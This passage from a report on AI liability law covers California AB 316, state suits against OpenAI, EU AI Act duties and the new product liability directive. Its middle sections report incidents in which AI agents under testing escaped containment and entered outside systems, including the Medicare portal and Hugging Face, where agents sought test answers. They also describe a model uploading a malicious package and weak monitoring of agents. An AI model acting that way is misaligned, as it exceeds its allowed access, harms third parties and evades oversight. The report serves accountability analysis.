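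The insurer's records could help show whether the reviewers really made the decisions. If they departed from the prediction in a quarter of cases, and more often for patients with unusual conditions, the defence would be convincing. If they did so once in a thousand cases, they were probably in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions they had little control over.

### What AB 316 bars and what it allows

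California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in a civil case that the system caused it autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, about whether they could have foreseen the harm, and about the fault of other people or companies. The person suing must still prove the rest of the case.

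Suppose an AI agent deletes a dentist's patient records, at a cost of $500,000. The firm that supplied the agent can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own initiative, but it can argue that a power cut had already destroyed the records or that the dentist had ignored repeated warnings to keep a backup. If a jury puts 40% of the fault on the dentist, the firm owes $300,000.

| Company | What is established | What is alleged or disputed | Would AB 316 bar the defence? |
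|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | The chatbot gave wrong advice, and the airline was negligent | Nothing of importance | Yes, if the airline argued that the chatbot acted on its own |
| Google | For the interim order, that the overview made false claims missing from its sources | Whether the ruling survives an appeal | No |
| OpenAI | Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT about suicide before his death | Whether ChatGPT caused his death, and whether his breach of the terms matters | No |
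| UnitedHealth | The insurer used nH Predict, and had told customers that clinical staff decided | The error rate, and whether reviewers were free to disagree with the tool | No |

AB 316 would therefore have affected only the weakest of the four defences, which failed even without it. The law may matter more for AI agents that work for hours without supervision, such as those in California's suit against OpenAI. Even then, courts will have to separate two nearly identical arguments. A company cannot plead that its agent acted autonomously, but it can offer evidence that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, so a good lawyer will present the first argument as the second.

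The law also does little about the problem of many hands. In the invented case of the refused nursing claims, it would stop the developer, the software firm and the insurer from blaming the software, but each could still blame the other two.

### Florida names the company and its chief executive

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, in what the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the first such suit by a state. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, four of the ten counts concern deceptive or unfair trade practices, two negligence, two product liability, one fraudulent misrepresentation and one public nuisance. Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, made children dependent on it and helped people plan violence, including a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. According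 to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, prosecutors had already opened a separate criminal investigation after reading the gunman's chats.

If a court treats ChatGPT as a product, Florida can argue that its design was defective without proving that OpenAI was careless. But product liability is hard to apply to ChatGPT because the law developed for physical goods, such as ladders, which don't produce a different result for each customer. ChatGPT may give one user good advice and another dangerous advice. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over the app's design but not over the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no appeal court reviewed that distinction.

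The Florida Attorney General's complaint (2026) contrasts how OpenAI promotes ChatGPT with how often it is wrong. It quotes Altman's description of one version as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and objects that the advertisements don't mention errors. OpenAI does display a short warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that this warning shifts the work of checking onto users, though they accept that some users, such as lawyers, have a professional duty to check. The warning is honest and probably helps careful people. But as a legal defence, it has the same weakness as Google's argument in Munich, because OpenAI sells the answers as reliable.

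Florida named Altman and five OpenAI companies as defendants, including the nonprofit parent that sets safety policy, the subsidiary that develops ChatGPT and the one that owns the technology. This makes it harder for any defendant to escape liability by blaming another. The case against Altman rests on claims that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and personally chose which features to release. American courts generally hold company officers liable for wrongs they took part in, but not merely because of their position.

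British bank regulators can look up a manager's duties in a document written in advance, whereas Florida will have to reconstruct Altman's duties from emails and testimony. The Character.AI case offers some precedent for trying. The judge refused to dismiss the company's two founders from the case because they were personally involved in the product, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented the plaintiff. That preliminary ruling concerned whether the court had power over the founders, not whether they were liable.

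OpenAI did not immediately comment on Florida's suit, The Next Web reported, but the company had denied wrongdoing in similar cases and pointed to improvements in how ChatGPT responds to distress. Eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide rules. None of these allegations has been tested at trial.

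### Whether blaming the software is useful

Scholars have long treated public anger at a computer as a mistake that helps the people behind it by making the computer a scapegoat. On this view, an insurer's customers who are angry with "the algorithm" are less likely to ask who bought it, set its targets and ignored the complaints.

Killoran and Park accept that AI systems can't be responsible for anything, and that companies can use them as scapegoats. But they argue that dismissing the public's blame wastes evidence. They sort it into three kinds:

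- **Ignorance:** people complain that they don't know how the system reached its result, which suggests that the designers explained too little.
- **Diminished control:** people complain that the system overruled or ignored them, which suggests that the organisation using it relied on it too heavily.
- **Condemnation:** people complain that the system did something no system should do, which suggests a failure in its design, its use or the rules that govern it.

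When a family complains that software overruled their doctor, they are describing a loss of control. That gives an investigator more reason to examine the insurer's targets for reviewers than the software's code. An insurer that sorted complaints by the kind of failure they describe might notice a problem in one region or with one disease long before a court did.

Killoran and Park's opinion article offers no data on how often such complaints identify the real cause. People may complain about a system that works well because they don't understand it, and they sometimes blame machines more than humans for the same mistakes, so the amount of blame is a poor measure of how badly a machine performed. Many rejected job applicants can't blame the software, because they don't know about it. Complaints are better evidence that something deserves investigation than of what went wrong.

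The two views are compatible as long as somebody has to investigate. New York's helpline sent one caller back to the employer, and better sorting would not have helped there. The scheme could be useful to a regulator that had to read a sample of complaints and ask the company for records.

Amazon blamed user error, rather than its software, for outages at its cloud business. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company's AI coding tools had contributed to the outages. In one case, in December 2025, engineers had let an AI agent called Kiro change a live system. Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of it, and a service that customers use to track their costs was down for 13 hours. Amazon said that an engineer had wider access than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool.

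Amazon may well be right to call the outage user error, since an agent can't delete a system it has no permission to change. But Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to blame the engineer instead. Blaming the engineer, an Amazon employee, doesn't reduce the company's legal liability, but it protects Kiro's reputation. It also leaves out why one engineer could give an agent that much power without anyone else's approval. Amazon later began requiring a second person to review such changes before they were made, a sensible precaution whether the engineer or the agent was at fault.

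## OpenAI's agents in 2026: the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions

Amazon could blame an engineer who had given Kiro too much access. But no customer was using OpenAI's agents when they got into other organisations' computer systems in 2026, and OpenAI had not intended the intrusions. The agents ran on experimental models that the company was still training and testing. In June they entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In July they attacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets. That left only OpenAI, its software and the owners of the breached systems to blame.

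### Eighty-four days to an email

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from another government body and failed. It then turned to the portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, where it retrieved both public and non-public data.

In November the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to trace who knew what, and is the source for most of the table. The entries for the notice to the Australian Signals Directorate and the first request for details come from *Guardian* reporting, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) summarises.

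| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, before dawn (still 18 June in California) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally after reviewing old training and test runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia staff find the email in a daily check |
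| 14 September | They start to check whether the report is right |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability, and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 22 September | Services Australia asks OpenAI for details for the first time |
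| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, discloses the incident at the United Nations in New York |

For nearly eight weeks OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. It then knew for 29 days before telling anyone in Australia, about three times as long as the news took to get from the public inbox to the prime minister's office. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The delay was risky, although waiting to be sure of the facts is normally sensible. The vulnerability was still there on 15 September, so anyone else who had found it in those 29 days could have used it too.

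OpenAI sent the five-paragraph email to an address where outside researchers would report website flaws. It used a researcher's language, describing a "security vulnerability" that its model had "identified". OpenAI disclosed that the model had read internal files and created a test file on the server, and offered a briefing. The security team may have been following its usual procedure for reporting flaws, but that procedure is better suited to reporting a flaw someone has noticed than an intrusion by the company's own model. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, and said that Altman did not mention the intrusion.

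### How bad was the portal?

Albanese told the United Nations that the agent had reached non-public files by getting around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI replied that its models "took actions we did not intend", but did not say what they were. Two days later, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agent might not have needed to get around any blocks. Archived copies suggested that the site sent every visitor to an area that required no password. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it unclear whether the incident was a hack in the normal sense.

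The email, which ministers released a few days later, does not fully support either version. The model created a file on a government server, which goes beyond reading a public web page. But it did so without a private account or password, and Services Australia's own tests confirmed that the portal was vulnerable. That vulnerability does not excuse the intrusion, though the portal should have been secure.

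A faulty portal also can't explain what the agents did elsewhere. Martin describes research by Transluce, one of the evaluators that later started work inside OpenAI. The research found public traces of the same groups of agents using real attack techniques on other websites in May and June. At the time, the agents were doing routine data searches unrelated to computer security.

Each side had a reason to stress the other's failure. If the agent had broken through real defences, Services Australia was the victim of a powerful new technology, and the government had a better argument for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027. If the portal had been open to anyone, the agency had been exposing data it considered non-public, and had then left a warning about it unread for a day and a half. The second explanation suited OpenAI, because a weaker portal made its model look less alarming.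 The agent's activity logs would probably show which explanation was right, but by late September neither side had released them. OpenAI told Martin it had nothing to add, and Services Australia didn't respond.

The tabled messages also show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the Australian government was ready to. Some of this worry was presumably ordinary caution, since publicising a flaw before fixing it makes it easier for others to exploit.

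### An apology in Sydney

In the end neither side attacked the other very hard. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised for the intrusions and for the company's handling of them. It also called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident which represents an emerging global challenge". This is true, but it is also a presentational strategy, because everyone shares responsibility for a global challenge. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), Albanese responded that OpenAI had been very constructive and open since the breach became public. His government wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, so it had little to gain from a long quarrel.

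OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, notes that Altman had declined to appear, which reduced the coverage. Kwon took no questions from reporters but had to answer the politicians. He called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". He said OpenAI would now notify victims immediately, even with partial information, monitor its models more closely during training, and review its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

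As in the English exam failure, acting to fix the problem is more likely to calm critics than talk alone. But outsiders can't yet check whether OpenAI has kept these promises, and an inquiry that has one morning to question a foreign company's executive has no simple way to find out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face days later, when Hugging Face told it. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

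The two companies announced the incident in July. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Altman telling OpenAI to keep everything related to it, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a 15-state coalition's demand for transparency and accountability. Such a letter takes little effort to write and can matter a great deal, because records of a test run are easy to delete.

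On 26 August OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) together with a technical report and a link to a separate investigation by METR. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, the company admitted that it had missed several signs, some of them weeks before the attack, that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and had failed to act on others. It also described the incident as a "warning shot" to the world, according to the headline of Muncaster's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (2026). Describing the incident as a warning makes the company sound more like an observer of the danger than the party responsible for it.

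By that date OpenAI had known about the Medicare intrusion for two weeks, and Australia did not learn of it for another two. Despite the August report, the company was still not telling people promptly about such incidents.

### California's case against the "rogue AI" story

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology was the first to sue, on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by causing its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems without permission, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The nonprofit cites AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls this suit "completely without merit".

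California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. Unlike Florida, he did not name Altman as a defendant. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. He also alleges that its testing is a public nuisance, which in law means something that interferes with rights shared by a whole community.

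In its suit, California criticizes how people had described the summer's events, complaining of "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

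The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), a report on this lawsuit, still describes agents that "went rogue". But calling the agents rogue doesn't have to excuse the company. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* explains that the nonprofit is also suing over hundreds of rogue agents, but alleges that OpenAI knew about them and failed to control them.

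California alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable and also that the models "do not behave predictably". Both can be true, because a developer can foresee that a poorly contained model will escape without being able to predict what it will do afterwards. The question for the court is how much OpenAI knew about the weaknesses in its containment. OpenAI's own August report, in which the company admits to missed warnings, helps the state here. So does the state's claim that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during training and testing that it keeps in the public versions.

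OpenAI has a reasonable answer to the second point. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers have to see what it does when nothing in its training makes it refuse. But a company that takes away one protection needs to rely more on the others, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't notice an attack lasting more than two days. (Uber took a similar risk in Tempe.)

### Eighty incidents, 27 of them public

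OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists intrusions at a repository of software packages, a German website and the foundation behind Wikipedia, among other cases. In one case, agents gained control of important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems, and some of those agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

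Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. In September OpenAI said it was verifying each case, starting with the most serious, and expected the work to take months. The 80 may also include escapes that never left OpenAI's own computers and harmed nobody else. The public can't judge whether these explanations hold, because it has no list of the other incidents and no definition of what counts as one.

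Bonta says his office couldn't get that information either. It subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and complains that the company sent little more than public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's charge that the company refused to give details about all the incidents it knew of. This is the state's account, filed less than seven weeks after the subpoena. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and some redactions may protect the organisations whose systems its agents entered. OpenAI also supplied the figure of 80, the most damaging number in the case.

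The fines may be too small to matter much to OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted every misleading advertisement or brochure separately, so the total could be far higher. The state also wants a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests models. An order to change its testing would probably matter more than the money, because a judge could keep checking whether OpenAI was obeying it.

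The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) gives the best short reason for the suit: the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Hugging Face and Services Australia had to investigate and repair the damage from tests they hadn't agreed to and didn't benefit from.

Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after being served, so OpenAI may not formally answer before mid-December. No court has tested any of the state's allegations.

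### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI replied publicly that the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". It said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, told the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and set up a system for disclosing further cases.

The factual part of this defence is right. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Johnson adds that METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to control them. But the defence is an example of what Hood calls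 herding. If every laboratory tests dangerous models behind weak barriers, that is a reason to sue more of them or to write a rule for all of them.

OpenAI calls the incidents "misaligned model activity", meaning that a model pursued its task in ways its developers didn't want. The description is accurate, but OpenAI is attributing the problem to the model, while California attributes it to the test environment and the managers who approved it. An engineer would want to fix the model as well as the way tests are set up and approved.

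Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

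Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The misconfiguration would have been a convenient excuse for them, since a model that believes it is in a simulation has no obvious reason to hold back. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which don't include a separate one reported by British government testers.

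This is a better explanation than most companies give of their accidents, because its two halves together prevent staff from blaming only the model and anyone else from blaming only a wrong connection. But Anthropic wrote it about itself, and chose which incidents to include and how to judge them.

Anthropic also used the Australian inquiry to look better than its competitor. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites. He added that it would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner", which was easy to promise because Anthropic had nothing to report.

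### Is telling people the same as answering to them?

A blog post gives a company's account of events without a forum to judge it. OpenAI decided when to publish its August report and what to include, and readers had no right to a reply. The Australian inquiry could ask questions but could not impose fines. Only California's suit could lead a court to compel OpenAI to produce its records and then order it to act on what they showed.

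It would still be unfair to treat the disclosures as mere public relations. Hugging Face already knew it had been attacked, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the July intrusion quiet. But Services Australia had noticed nothing in 84 days and might never have found out. A company that cared only about avoiding blame could have been tempted not to tell it. That temptation was probably weaker than it seems, because by 12 August the attorneys general had already told OpenAI to preserve its records on Hugging Face, and someone reading them might have found the Medicare intrusion too. Even so, OpenAI volunteered the information, which led to a national scandal.

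This gives companies a reason not to look for problems. A company that searches billions of old test runs, as OpenAI did, and reports 80 losses of control looks much worse than a competitor that never searched. NASA's confidential reporting system exists because pilots faced the same incentive. California would answer that it is suing over unsafe tests and misleading statements, not over the disclosures. That distinction may not reassure a lawyer at another laboratory who is deciding how thoroughly to search.

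The disclosures were therefore partly accountability and partly blame management, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of each. The most useful evidence would be the list of all 80 incidents, with the dates on which OpenAI discovered each one and told the victim. If OpenAI told victims who were unaware of an incident as quickly as those who already knew, its good intentions would be easier to believe.

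### What the law required OpenAI to report

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Some reporting rules already existed, but they fitted these incidents badly.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What must be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
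| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | The developer, to the state | Broadly similar incidents | 72 hours |
| The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI | The developer, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches involving its model | 5 days for such a breach |
| Australia's data breach scheme | The organisation that held the data, to the privacy regulator and the people affected | Breaches of personal information likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess the breach |

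Under SB 53, losing control of an advanced model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test, and lawyers could dispute whether what they did next was still part of that test.

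The reporting rules in the table fit the Medicare intrusion even less well, and probably none of them obliged OpenAI to tell Services Australia anything. The Australian scheme probably didn't apply because, by OpenAI's account, the agent saw no personal information. Even if it had applied, the duty to report would have fallen on Services Australia. The European code is designed for models on the EU market, and this was an internal model that had entered an Australian website.

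OpenAI was slow by the standards of its own industry. Counting from 12 August, a five-day deadline would have expired on 17 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August. OpenAI sent its email two weeks after the later date. But reports under SB 53 and the European code go to a government office, not to the victim, and California keeps them confidential, so OpenAI could have met either deadline while Services Australia's portal stayed open to other intruders.

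A deadline that starts at discovery also does nothing about the first eight weeks, when OpenAI hadn't looked. It may even discourage companies from looking, much as the rules on TÜV Rheinland's inspections made it safer for the auditor to know less. A reporting law would therefore need to require AI developers to monitor their agents during tests and keep the logs, and to penalize failure to monitor at least as heavily as late reporting. Lower penalties for incidents that a company finds and reports quickly would also help.

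Governments would also have to act on reports quickly. OpenAI wrote to an inbox that Services Australia checked once a day, even though the agency has a cybersecurity centre that works around the clock. A law that gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident is of limited use if the report then goes unread for 36 hours and it takes another week for anyone to tell the prime minister.

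## European Union law: duties along the supply chain and the new product liability rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties while firms are still building, selling and installing a system, whereas incident reports reach a regulator only after something has gone wrong. Regulators enforce the Act mainly with fines. It gives injured people no right to damages, so they have to claim under other laws, above all the EU's rules on defective products. A new version of those rules applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and it leaves less room for blame avoidance than the AI Act does.

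### What providers and deployers must do

The Act's strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. AI used as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. The firm that develops a system and markets it under its own name is its "provider", and the firm that uses it is its "deployer". Companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties as model providers.

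The table condenses the articles on high-risk systems in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* and the Act's rules for model providers.

| Firm | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model for regulators and for firms that build on it; test the most powerful models for serious risks and reduce those risks |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks and quality, document and register the system, assess its conformity before sale, keep the logs it controls, correct faults |
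| Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, tell the people affected, stop using a dangerous system |

For nearly all the uses in Annex III, providers check and declare for themselves that their systems meet the Act's requirements. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception, but even their providers can avoid assessment by an outside body if they follow official European standards. AI inside a regulated product is assessed under the procedure for that product. A manufacturer allowed to assess its own product can still do so after adding high-risk AI if it follows standards that cover all the AI requirements.

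A company that sells hiring software assesses its own compliance, without the outside certifier that PIP, the breast implant manufacturer, had to satisfy. Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, and Europe has few bodies qualified to assess the software instead. But companies' declarations of compliance will provide little assurance unless regulators check some of them.

A firm further down the supply chain becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. For example, a supermarket that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank its job applicants becomes a provider. It must then test and document the system almost as if it had built it, so it can't defend itself by saying that it only bought a chatbot.

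The chatbot's developer is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the supermarket comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, which compares the old and new wording, shows that amendments in 2026 made this duty more specific. The developer must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. If it refuses, it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

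### Classifying and contracting out

The developer can avoid these duties by adding one sentence that clearly specifies that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It then doesn't owe the supermarket documents, access or any other help under this rule. The exception has a fair purpose, since the maker of a writing assistant shouldn't have to prepare evidence for every use a customer might invent. But the sentence is easy to add, and it leaves the supermarket as the provider without the records it needs. Regulators should reject the sentence when a developer adds it and then knowingly sells to recruiters.

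A developer of general-purpose models can't avoid its duties as completely. It must still give firms that build on its model basic information about what the model can do and where it falls short, but not about how it performs when assessing supermarket job applicants.

Firms can also settle much of the division of duties by contract. A company that puts its brand on another firm's high-risk system normally becomes the provider, but the Act allows a contract to allocate the duties differently. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and tools must agree in writing what information and access the suppliers will give. The agreement has to let the provider comply fully, but the firms write it themselves, and a start-up has little bargaining power against a large developer. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

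A provider may also decide that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk because, for example, it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessor. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it should exclude most software that scores job applicants. The provider must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The original Act would also have required a short summary of the reasons in the database, but the 2026 amendments removed that requirement to reduce costs, so a rejected applicant will see which exemption the company claimed but not why. Regulators can still demand the full assessment, and the database will give them a list of companies to ask, which New York's enforcers never had.

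Some uses need no exemption because Annex III doesn't list them. It lists health insurers' pricing and risk assessment, but not their decisions on claims. The invented insurer that uses AI to help refuse home nursing would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, unless it was acting for a public authority.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. That July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up their supervisory authorities.

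| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes intimate images of real people without their consent; marking of synthetic content by generators already on sale before August 2026 |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
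| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Some duties kept their original date. These include the duties of companies whose AI talks directly to people or whose users make deepfakes, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The National Law Review therefore warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause.

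Older systems get a further exemption. If a vendor sells one copy of a hiring system on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling that system to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long for most. But it gives vendors a reason to describe each update as minor, much as Boeing described MCAS as an addition to an existing system.

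### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Liability under it is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. (As first published, it applied to products marketed "after" that date, while the old rules covered those marketed before it, which left products launched on the day itself under neither. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.)

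Lawyers had argued for years about whether the 1985 rules covered software. The new directive explicitly covers it, and according to the preamble, this applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet. The directive excludes only free and open-source software that nobody developed or supplied commercially.

The preamble also excludes mere information, which may become an important defence for chatbot companies. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that a newspaper is not a defective product merely because its health advice is wrong. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are only information too. One difference is that the company designs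 software that generates an answer for each user, while a newspaper prints the same column for everyone.

The manufacturer is liable for the whole product, including defective components that it integrated or allowed others to integrate. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then sells it counts as a manufacturer. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. If no responsible firm in the EU can be found, a shop or other distributor becomes liable unless it names such a firm or its own supplier within a month.

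Manufacturers are usually not liable for defects that arose after the sale. They remain liable, however, if the defect came from an update under their control or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. An AI company that replaces its model after the sale is therefore still liable for defects in the new version.

### Disclosure and presumptions

A claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and can take steps to protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence would otherwise be several million lines of logs. If the defendant doesn't disclose what it should, the court must presume that the product was defective.

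This rule might have changed the Florida case over Tesla's Autopilot, in which the judge ordered Tesla only to pay the costs caused by its failure to find crash data that it held. If a European court had found that the data was at Tesla's disposal, it could have presumed that the car was defective, even if Tesla had only been careless in its search, and Tesla would have had to prove otherwise.

Courts can only order a company to disclose evidence that exists, so a company that never recorded which version of a model was running has nothing to hand over. The AI Act's logging rules should help. Courts must also presume that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. According to the directive's preamble, this includes failing to build in the logging the law requires. But the logging rules for high-risk AI don't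 apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so postponing the AI Act has also weakened the liability rules.

Sometimes the evidence is available but too complicated for the claimant to use. If a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or causal link but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. How much this helps depends on the country. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so a likely defect would otherwise not be enough. In Ireland, claimants only have to show that something is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little.

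Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. They can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict or remove this defence. AI developers are likely to rely on it, since even experts often can't explain why a model behaves as it does. But a developer can discover that a model gives dangerous answers without understanding why, and ordinary testing would often have been enough to do so.

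### When one of three firms is insolvent

Suppose an app for people with diabetes recommends far too much insulin, and a patient suffers permanent injuries that cost €1 million. A start-up made the app, another company supplied the AI model and a third supplied the glucose sensor. All three products were defective, and the court attributes 50% of the loss to the start-up, which is insolvent, 30% to the model developer and 20% to the sensor maker.

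If each firm pays only its own share, the patient receives €300,000 from the developer and €200,000 from the sensor maker, for a total of €500,000. The directive requires joint and several liability, so the patient can claim the full €1 million from either firm, as long as that firm can pay. The firm that pays can then claim a contribution from the other under national law. If they divide the start-up's share in proportion to their own shares, the developer ends up paying €600,000 and the sensor maker €400,000.

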